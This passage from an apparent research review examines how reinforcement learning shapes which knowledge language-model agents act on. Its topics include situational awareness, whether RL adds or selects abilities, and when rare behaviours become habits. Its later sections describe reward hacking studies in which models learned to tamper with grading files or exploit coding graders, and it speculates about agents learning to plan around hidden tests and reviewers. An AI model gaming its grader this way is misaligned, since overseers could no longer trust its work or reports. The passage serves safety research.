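Even useful knowledge can hinder an agent. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge its own situation at each step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean egg in a microwave. The model should act on its first idea if that was right, think again if that would let it correct itself, and request a hint from a store of advice only if both would fail.

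The model took hints on 15% of its actions and scored 84%. Two other methods that supplied knowledge at every step scored 75% and 78% with the same base model. The methods also differ in other ways, so the number of hints may not explain the whole gap. But for Gemma 2B, a smaller model without this training, a method that added knowledge at every step scored 4%, compared with 9% for a simpler method without it. More facts help an agent only if it can tell which ones to act on, which is the frame problem.

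### Using what it read in training

Those hints appear in the prompt, but most of what a model knows about AI training is stored in its parameters. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act on such knowledge when the prompt barely refers to it, an ability they called *out-of-context reasoning*. They were interested in it as a building block of *situational awareness*, which means that a model knows it is a model and knows whether it is being trained, tested or used.

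"Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" reports an experiment that trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description stated that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another document stated that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. The training data had no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompt asked how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather. To reply in German, the model had to connect two facts from training, neither of which was in the prompt, and act on them without first reasoning in writing.

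When the training data repeated the same descriptions word for word, accuracy was about zero, even when the prompt named the chatbot. When the data instead included 300 paraphrases of each description, the models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better. So a model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to act on it.

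Berglund and colleagues add that the model must also recognise that a fact applies to itself. They imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medication. He won't look for the medication until he realises that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know exactly how developers test language models but not use that knowledge, because it doesn't connect it with its own situation.

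GPT-3 is now a very old model, and newer work, such as Tice and colleagues' experiment with filtered pretraining data, suggests that training text can affect a model's behaviour more easily than these experiments implied. Calderon and colleagues also found that models recall what they were trained on better when they write out their reasoning, which Berglund and colleagues didn't allow. Researchers have since used invented documents to give models beliefs about their graders too, and those beliefs matter for whether RL teaches agents to plan around the graders.

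### General and local knowledge

*General knowledge* includes the fact that graders exist and sometimes check only what is easy to check. *Local knowledge* is about how this particular grader works. For the invoice bug, it would include whether the hidden tests have a time limit and whether the reviewer reads past the first page. Pretraining data describes software testing in many different wordings, and the chatbot experiments suggest that this variety is what makes a fact usable. The same data may describe one company's tests in a single document or not at all.

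An agent can sometimes look up a fact it lacks, but only if it thinks to look. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave agents simple requests in simulated phone environments, such as deleting old documents to free up space. Any current model can explain that deleting a file without a backup is risky, and the agent can check the backup service to find out whether a particular file has one. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. They discarded scenarios that every model passed, so the score exaggerates how often agents would fail on ordinary requests. It still shows that general knowledge doesn't guarantee that an agent will look for the relevant local facts.

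Other local facts can't be looked up, and an agent has to learn them by acting. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports experiments with a training stage for this. The model acts in an environment, then practises predicting what it will observe after each action. It earns reward if its prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened. It gets no reward for completing tasks and sees no expert examples. In ALFWorld, this stage alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%. In simulated customer service, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 31.9% to 38.8%.

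Pretraining had already exposed these models to text about kitchens and customer service, but they still had to learn how these particular environments respond to their actions. Adding the extra stage before ordinary RL on task success also raised the success rate over RL alone, from 81.0% to 87.9% in the household tasks and from 38.0% to 43.7% in customer service. Some of this gain may come from a better habit of thinking ahead rather than from facts about the particular environments. The household gain was at least as large on test tasks that differed from the training tasks, which supports that explanation.

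How the model learns also matters. Training it to imitate the recorded observations in the same household data, without reasoning about them, lowered its success rate from 13.0% to 2.8%.

A more capable model doesn't always make up for a lack of experience in a particular environment. GPT-5, prompted but not trained on these environments, scored 49.3% on the household tasks, far below the small model after RL. In customer service it scored 59.3%, well above the trained model. So a pretrained agent may still need many episodes to learn how its grader behaves.

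### A limit on scope, or a lack of skill?

All this could mean either that language models have a lasting limit on how much of their knowledge they can use, or that they lack a skill that further training will supply.

Several results favour the second reading. Schmied and colleagues trained two smaller Gemma models with RL, and both lost less reward to bad choices. The 2-billion-parameter model also tried more of the buttons, and when the researchers added a bonus for pressing untried ones, it covered about 70% of them instead of 50%. They had measured the knowing-doing gap itself in a larger model than these, so their main results don't show directly how much RL closes it. Qiao and colleagues' training improved a model's judgement of when it needed help. Newer models also tend to do better on the impossible tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, while its predecessor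 avoided 44.5%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on those tasks than the older DeepSeek R1, although it did better on Li and colleagues' pairs.

Prompting helps less than it appears to. Wu and colleagues substantially raised two models' scores by telling them to check first whether a task was feasible. But all the tasks were impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any task infeasible would also have scored higher. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models and found a reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04, in only one of the twelve combinations. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. If the models only needed a reminder to use what they know, these instructions should have worked better. The models seem to need better judgement about when a fact applies, which a sentence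 in the prompt doesn't provide.

In one sense the first reading has to be right, because no planner can consider everything. But that doesn't determine which facts an agent leaves out, and the car-wash failures may be a poor guide to whether an agent will overlook its grader. Probably no one trained these models heavily on whether a car has to be at the car wash. In RL, however, the grader scores the agent in every episode, so if thinking about the grader raises the score, training can reinforce that thinking. (Whether RL would add this ability or select one the model already shows occasionally is a separate question.) Developers therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will keep overlooking its grader just because it overlooks other things.

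By the same reasoning, further training is less likely to help people whose interests the score doesn't reflect. If the patch breaks another team's monthly report and no test checks for this, the agent won't learn from its score to consider that team, however much it knows about how offices work. Further training could therefore make an agent very attentive to its grader but leave it careless about everyone else.

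## Does reinforcement learning add knowledge or teach a model when to use what it has?

In most experiments so far, RL has made models do reliably what they could already do occasionally. It has added fewer new abilities, although longer training and harder problems do seem to add some. If the same holds for the coding agent, it won't learn from RL that companies use hidden tests, but it may well learn to consider them every time it fixes a bug. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems, though, and only partly applies to planning around people.

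### Counting successes over many attempts

A language model picks each token partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another attempt. The usual way to measure this is *pass@k*. The model attempts each problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

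and the score on a test is the average over its problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the problem adds almost nothing to the score at *k* = 1, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 92%.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as *k* grows. Suppose an erratic model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a steady model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the steady model scores 50% and the erratic model 10%. With 64 attempts, the steady model still scores 50%, but the erratic model scores 99.9%.

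Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern when they compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them. *Distillation*, which trains a model on the written solutions of a stronger model, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

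With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The base model solved 25 of these problems and reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them. The RL-trained model did so on 23 out of 25. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) take the opposing view that RL promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, an improvement that a count of final answers would miss. Yue and colleagues' check doesn't support this view, but it covers very few problems. Guessing matters much less in coding, where a program has to pass all its tests.

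Whether a base model counts as able to solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. With an astronomical number, random typing would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to be practical. That is a fair reply about capability, but a company that deploys a coding agent usually takes the agent's first patch. A consideration that comes up in one attempt out of 500 therefore has almost no effect on the agent's work until something makes it more common.

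### Letting the trained model choose and the base model write

Pass@k compares outcomes and says little about what has changed inside the model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its trained version out of parts:

1. They recorded the trained model's internal activity as it reasoned, averaged over each sentence. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few recurring components, then sorted the sentences. They allowed it only 5–15 components, so each had to stand for a general kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
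2. For each kind of step, they fitted a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes a model towards some behaviour when added to its internal activity. They fitted these vectors in the base model, at places where it would have continued the trained model's text differently.
3. They then let the base model write. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which kind of step should come next, and the matching vector pushed the base model towards it.
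4. Finally, they measured how much of the gap in accuracy this combination closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{combined} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

In four pairs where the training was RL, the combination closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only about 5–12% of the tokens. The figure for models trained on a teacher's outputs was 11%. (That average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%.) The fairest comparison is between two models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended up about equally accurate:

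| Test | Training | Base | Combined | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | RL | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GSM8K | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| MATH500 | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| MATH500 | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Held-out MATH problems | RL | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 49% |
| Held-out MATH problems | Distillation | 65.7% | 69.7% | 97.5% | 13% |

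The choice of step matters. In two of the RL pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two tests, but applying a randomly chosen kind of step closed only 20–28%. Vectors pointing in random directions made the base model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows. Their results support this best for easy problems and small models. On the two harder tests, the combination closed only about half the gap for the 7-billion-parameter RL pair and 49–60% for the 32-billion one. The rest of the gap could come from skill that RL added, or from timing that fifteen vectors are too crude to convey. They raise the same doubt about the distilled models, whose low scores might reflect the limits of the vectors rather than new ways of reasoning.

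### A few words that redirect the rest

In a cruder experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with RL, which nearly doubled its accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They then generated solutions with the base model, but used the RL-trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions.

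| How the response was written | Accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, plus the base model's own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Borrowing the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and borrowing only the opening word recovered 35%. The borrowed tokens also made the base model's responses almost twice as long, so a few choices changed everything that followed. After RL, the model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by rule more than halved the base model's accuracy, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. Similarly, the instructions barely improved the car-wash answers.

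The 90.5% result shows that the difference between the two models is concentrated in a few places, but it doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability to choose what to write there. The RL-trained model supplied every replacement, so the replacements could have carried over what it had learned. In a sample of successful responses, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary words and paraphrases, and some were numbers.

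In this experiment too, the base model caught up with the RL-trained one at 256 attempts (61.6% and 61.4%), but the mixture of the two reached 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that an RL-trained model's own score at large *k* therefore understates the value of the choices it has learned, which help more when combined with the base model's variety.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), the first few tokens of the response accounted for nearly all of the gain from RL. Wang and colleagues made the base model Olmo-3-7B start each response with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. In their own RL runs, training raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed the model's later choices much less.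 The two studies used different models, training problems and length limits, so it isn't clear why the opening mattered so much more in one than in the other.

The effect of the word "Okay" comes from the training data. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the middle stage of Olmo's base training, so the model had learned that text beginning this way goes on to reason carefully. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the training. Starting with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited sample. That model had responded to a factorisation problem by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. After a similar edit, "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

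This complicates the claim that base models can already reason. Olmo's developers included worked reasoning in its base training, and RL then made the model more likely to follow the pattern of those examples. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they note that RL has also tended to help Llama models less. So what RL can bring out depends on the model's earlier training data, including material the developers added on purpose.

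For the coding agent, a comparable opening might be "Let me see how this will be tested". If text that starts this way usually goes on to discuss test cases and reviewers, RL could widen most of the plans that follow just by making that line more common. None of these studies tested this, but the comparison suggests that a very small change in the model could produce a large change in the scope of its plans.

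### Learning where the grader looks

Some of what RL improves is layout rather than reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RL on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all the checkpoints together so that they could compare the same internal features across training. The features that grew the most had to do with layout, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps.

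The grader rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside a special marker. At first the model was right 27.5% of the time but got credit for only 5.0%. After RL, it was right 30.8% of the time and got credit for 17.5%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from putting answers inside the marker. Adding the strengthened features to the original model produced a similar gain in credited answers.

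Du and colleagues also took 29 school mathematics problems that a related base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but solved after RL. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved 60% of the problems within four attempts, so a fairer test of whether RL can add something would use problems that the base model almost never solves.

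They qualify their conclusion. When they trained for another 2,000 steps without reducing the size of the updates, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also found a group of features that the RL-trained model needed for arithmetic. Switching these features on in the base model added only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from RL. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the base model. The tests of whether the features were needed gave clear results only in the smallest of three model sizes.

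They also compared RL with putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, which requires no training. The examples raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL achieved. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Venhoff and colleagues' steering also left much more unexplained on harder problems. Easy tests seem to overstate how much of RL's benefit comes from teaching a model when to use what it already has.

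### What RL can't select, and what it may add

If RL mostly selects among behaviours a model already has, it should fail when the model lacks the right one. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic on made-up symbols to control which methods a 1.5-billion-parameter model knew. In one type of problem, the model is given a starting value and must find the result of a series of operations. In the other, it is given the result and must find the starting value. A solver can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or undo them from the end, which suits the second.

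Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained some models on forward solutions only, some on backward solutions only, and some on a random mixture. All three started at about 80% accuracy on short problems. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at around 60% and the backward-only models at around 50%. The models trained on both methods reached at least 95%, because RL taught them to match the method to the problem. The researchers never saw RL produce a new method. It made known methods more reliable on longer problems, but only when the RL problems were harder than those in the earlier training.

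That last result may explain part of the disagreement in this literature. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve, and Du and colleagues cite this finding against the view that RL only selects. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for RL that follows a curriculum. A model that chains together twenty familiar steps without error can solve problems it would almost never have solved before, even if no single step is new. Whether this counts as new knowledge depends partly on how the term is defined, but for predicting what an agent will do, it is a new ability.

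The card game Hanabi is closer to planning around other people. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to work out their hand from the others' hints. *Playing with Fire*, a study of what carries over when RL trains a language-model agent, presented the game in formats that gave the model different amounts of information about the state of play. A 4-billion-parameter model improved greatly on the information-rich formats it trained on, but its gains did not carry over to a format that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training on one format sometimes made it worse at another. A 120-billion-parameter model, which started out better at Hanabi, carried its gains over to every new format.

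The study attributes the difference to how well each model could play before RL. That fits the arithmetic experiment, although a model thirty times larger differs in much more than its knowledge of Hanabi. For the smaller model, RL seems to have taught it to use the information it was given without supplying what was missing. Similarly, if a coding agent's training environment always describes the hidden tests in the prompt, the agent may learn to use the description well and still not think of hidden tests when the prompt doesn't mention them.

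RL did improve the small Hanabi model's reasoning outside Hanabi. The researchers built 10,000 exercises in working out what each player could know about the hidden cards, which the model at first almost never got right. Training on them raised its score on hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi from 15% to 37%, with eight attempts per problem, and further RL on Hanabi raised it to 61%. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether the original model could have found those solutions with more tries, but a gain on problems so unlike the training task means that training did more than teach the model to handle one format.

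### Recalling facts

An agent's plan depends on facts as well as reasoning steps. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models to answer general-knowledge questions immediately, without reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training, so the models could not simply have learned the test answers during RL.

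Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 27% on average relative to the starting score. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30% to 46% and a 72-billion-parameter model rose from 35% to 50%. Ordinary training on the correct answers to the same questions helped much less. Some of the gain could come from learning what sort of answer a dataset expects, but most of it remained when the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

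The pattern at large *k* matches the mathematics results. After RL, one or two attempts were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, but by 256 attempts the original model could usually produce the same facts. Yang and colleagues also let the original models answer each test question 128 times and checked which of their failures RL repaired:

| Correct answers in 128 attempts before RL | Share of failures repaired by RL |
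|---|---|
| None | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

RL thus mostly helped with facts that the model could already recall sometimes, but it also made some answers reliable that hadn't appeared once in 128 attempts. The training questions that the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts were also the most useful. They made up about 18% of the training data, and training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. The model still occasionally answered one correctly during training, and RL reinforced that answer. How rare an action can be before RL misses it depends on how many attempts the training run makes. On SimpleQA, a set of very obscure questions, the models scored only about 4–5% before RL, and RL barely changed that.

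*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses prompts to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to retrieve. The prompts tell the model how to move through a hierarchy of categories but give no facts. If the model then answers a question it previously got wrong, it must already have had the fact but failed to retrieve it.

These results are the most relevant to a model's knowledge of people and institutions because they concern facts rather than proof steps. They also suggest that RL can make facts easier to recall even if they never came up in RL training. If this holds for coding agents, a developer can't tell from the training tasks alone which knowledge RL has made easier to recall. But these studies only test recall of facts, so they measure available knowledge and not attended scope.

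### From mathematics to reviewers

Some of this will likely carry over, because RL can reinforce a thought about a reviewer in the same way as a check on a sum, provided that the thought already occurs in some attempts. If the coding agent considers the hidden tests in 5% of its attempts and those attempts score better, the mathematics results suggest that RL could make this routine. A few tests of the agent before RL would probably miss the habit, since at a 5% rate even ten tests have a 60% chance of never showing it.

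It is much less certain that the agent starts at 5%. Base models reason well after "Okay" because their training data contains many examples of problems followed by careful reasoning. But an article explaining that companies hide their tests doesn't show someone handling a bug report with those tests in mind. Only measurements on agents, not mathematics scores, can show how often agents think of hidden tests before RL.

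Selection during RL cannot bring out a fact about a particular grader that the model has never encountered, such as that the reviewer reads only the first page of a patch. RL can still teach the agent to write patches whose first page looks good, because those patches score better, so the agent can become well adapted to its grader without representing the grader in its plans. Du and colleagues' model learned to put its answers inside the marker in much the same way, and may have learned only a formatting habit.

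The experiments are also small compared with the training of leading models. Most use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and train them for a few hundred to a few thousand RL steps on problems with short, checkable answers. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might go beyond the base model through longer training and many-step interaction with an environment. Coding agents get both, so it would be a poor assumption in a safety case for them that RL only selects among abilities the base model already has.

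The loss that Yue and colleagues found at large *k* may also matter for scope. Their RL-trained models no longer solved some problems that the base models had occasionally solved. If RL has the same effect on considerations, a base model that sometimes took into account who else used the invoice totals might stop doing so after RL, because it never improved the model's score.

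## When does a rarely used piece of knowledge become a habit, and how far does the habit spread?

RL reinforces only thoughts that appear in successful attempts, so whether a coding agent learns to plan around hidden tests depends partly on how often it thinks of them before RL begins. It is hard to say how often is enough for a commercial model, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining or what the best decision would have been at each step. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by building a small world in which they knew both things. They found that a single count, made before training, predicts fairly well whether a rare behaviour will become a habit.

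### A key that sometimes jams

In the text puzzle, an agent has to leave a room, but obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. The game reports every failure as "nothing", so an agent whose key has just failed can't tell whether the lock has changed or the key has jammed.

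Let *ν* be the chance that the lock has changed, and *k* the number of times the key has failed. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, says how strongly an ideal agent should believe that the lock has changed:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key jams. If 5% of locks have changed, the agent's belief that this lock has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Suppose the agent has time for only one more try. After one failure, the key has about a 63% chance of working (0.79 × 0.8) and the hammer has a 21% chance. After two failures, the key has about a 35% chance and the hammer 57%. The agent should therefore try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

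Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated 9 million games with a scripted player that follows this formula, and trained small language models on them from scratch. After two failures, the player switches to the hammer 57% of the time, although switching is always the better choice by then. The models learned to switch 56% of the time. Training on these games stands in for pretraining, but lets the researchers control how often a model tries the hammer.

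The researchers then applied RL, with a reward for leaving the room in time. Even though the key usually works, the models became more decisive both in sticking with it after one failure and in switching to the hammer after two. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. When 30% of the locks had changed, one failure was reason enough to switch, and the probability of doing so rose from 67% to 84%. But all these models had tried the hammer often before RL.

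### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

The RL method in these experiments, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. In the simplest version, the *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group of *N* attempts:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

Training makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative one less likely. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, it has an advantage of 15/16 and each of the others has −1/16, so the model moves towards whatever the successful attempt did. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt scores the same as the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

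This is why a rare action can stay rare. If every attempt in a group uses the key after the lock has changed, they all fail, so training doesn't discourage using the key. Meanwhile, using the key still earns reward in the ordinary games.

Groups like this are common in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how common for rewards that are simply right or wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its group is silent with probability

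$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

In a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would give a model nothing to learn from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 190 problems that the model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts, and the reward signal vanished.

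### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the hammer rarer by having a second player, who switches to it only after four failures, play most of the games. Switching that late earns no reward in the RL stage. When 1 in 23 of the recorded decisions after two failures was a switch, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups learned to use the hammer. When it was 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. RL also cut these models' small initial probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

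What predicted the outcome was the number of groups in which at least one attempt could be expected to switch and win. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of doing so, and a run contains *G* groups of *N* attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = G\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

The researchers calculated *D* for 400 runs before training and fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{learns}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\exp(-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D)\right)$$

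A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, and the agent can fix some bugs only in attempts where it considers a particular fact about the company. The table uses invented values of *p* and takes its curve from the puzzle. The last column gives the chance that the developer would never have seen the behaviour in 1,000 trial attempts before RL.

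| Chance per attempt of using the fact and succeeding | Expected successful groups | Chance that RL makes it a habit | Chance of not seeing it in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.6 | under 1% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 16 | about 19% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 159 | over 99% | 37% |

If the agent uses the fact ten times as often, a habit that was unlikely to form can become nearly certain to form. In the bottom row, more than a third of developers who ran 1,000 trials would never see the behaviour, even though RL was about to make it routine.

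This is only an illustration, not a forecast for large models. The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and the threshold of 35 is specific to that puzzle world and training method. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, multiplied the number of groups needed by two to three. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but current coding agents are all far larger. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also looked at OLMo-3-7B, a real pretrained model, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough for them to run RL on it.

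The illustration also assumes that only the rare behaviour can succeed. This holds for the hammer when the lock has changed, but often not for hidden tests. In the earlier example, the coding agent fixed 60% of bugs without considering the tests and 66% when it did. Most groups would include attempts that passed without considering the tests, so an attempt that considered them would get little extra credit. On average, RL would still reinforce considering the tests, but much more weakly than using the hammer. For facts like this, the count probably overstates how easily habits form.

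### More attempts or more problems?

The count explains some results that the number of attempts does not. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the researchers used groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. At 256 attempts per group, the total covers only 400 problems. About one lock in twenty has changed, so the hammer can win in at most about 20 groups, well short of 35. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned, because each repetition gave the model a new chance to try the hammer.

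A longer run also helped. When switching appeared in 1 of 232 decisions in the games, no run had learned to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. An agent that shows no interest in its reviewer after one RL run may therefore still develop it in a longer one. Continuing a run worked better than restarting, because each restart discarded the model's progress. One uninterrupted run succeeded for 9 of 10 models, but when the researchers split the same amount of training into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 models had even one start that succeeded.

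Repetition helped even more than the count predicts, because the count uses the model's chance of success before RL, and that chance rises with practice. With groups of four and a fixed number of groups, 6 of 10 runs learned when each problem appeared once, and all 10 learned when each appeared 32 times. The models also got better at switching when given problems from outside the training set, so they hadn't just memorised the training problems.

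### All the rules or none

The researchers tested switching on nine pairs of obstacles and tools in the puzzle. A model rarely learned to give up on one tool, such as the key for the chest, without also learning to give up on the others, such as the torch for the ice wall. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch on none of the pairs. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on some but not all in only 19.

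In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other obstacles had taught it something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one", and it applied this to the remaining obstacle as well.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that this happened because all the rules in their world, including 30 filler rules, share one pattern. The models learned to switch from all of them together, so a success with any obstacle would strengthen the same mechanism. They haven't looked inside the models to check. The explanation is plausible, but the shared pattern also makes the puzzle an easy case for generalisation, because hidden tests, tired reviewers and budget meetings have much less in common than the puzzle's 39 obstacles.

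Near the threshold, whether a model learns depends on chance, so the same model may learn in one training run and not in another. A developer who trains a large model only once can't tell from the result what a second run would have produced.

### From one exploit to others

Experiments on *reward hacking* offer a more realistic test of how far a habit spreads. In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic problems that they could either solve or get around by tampering with the files. The researchers could check the arithmetic exactly, so they always knew whether a model had solved the problem or tampered.

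When the researchers applied RL to eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to tamper. They then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. They kept every example that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. After training on these examples, the models still almost never cheated, but most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters began cheating early in RL, and one ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the same RL produced almost no cheating.

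This fits the view that RL needs at least a few successes to reinforce, although the paper did not count successful groups. Llama-3.1-8B never picked up the habit even after seeing the examples, so other factors matter too. The examples also provided more than a document about flawed graders would, because they showed a model exploiting one during a task.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the models ordinary programming problems. Of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, 4% used a shortcut before any of this training and 41% did after RL. These shortcuts differed from those in the arithmetic problems, so the models hadn't just repeated a memorised trick. The researchers concluded that a disposition to exploit the grading had spread. But both settings involve code and tests, so it spread only between fairly similar tasks.

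Other researchers found less spread when they used a greater variety of exploits. They reported on an AI alignment forum that they had trained two much larger open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on many exploitable coding environments. Both models learned to exploit the graders and did so in some unfamiliar environments too. In others, they tried the first shortcut they thought of and gave up when it failed. The researchers' best guess is that the models had acquired a toolkit of tricks and only a weak drive to look for new ones. (They add that longer or better-tuned training might have changed this.)

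A single pattern common to all the training problems may spread more easily than a collection of separate tricks. If an agent can succeed by learning a separate trick for each kind of task, it has less need to learn a general one.

### From exploits to wider misbehaviour

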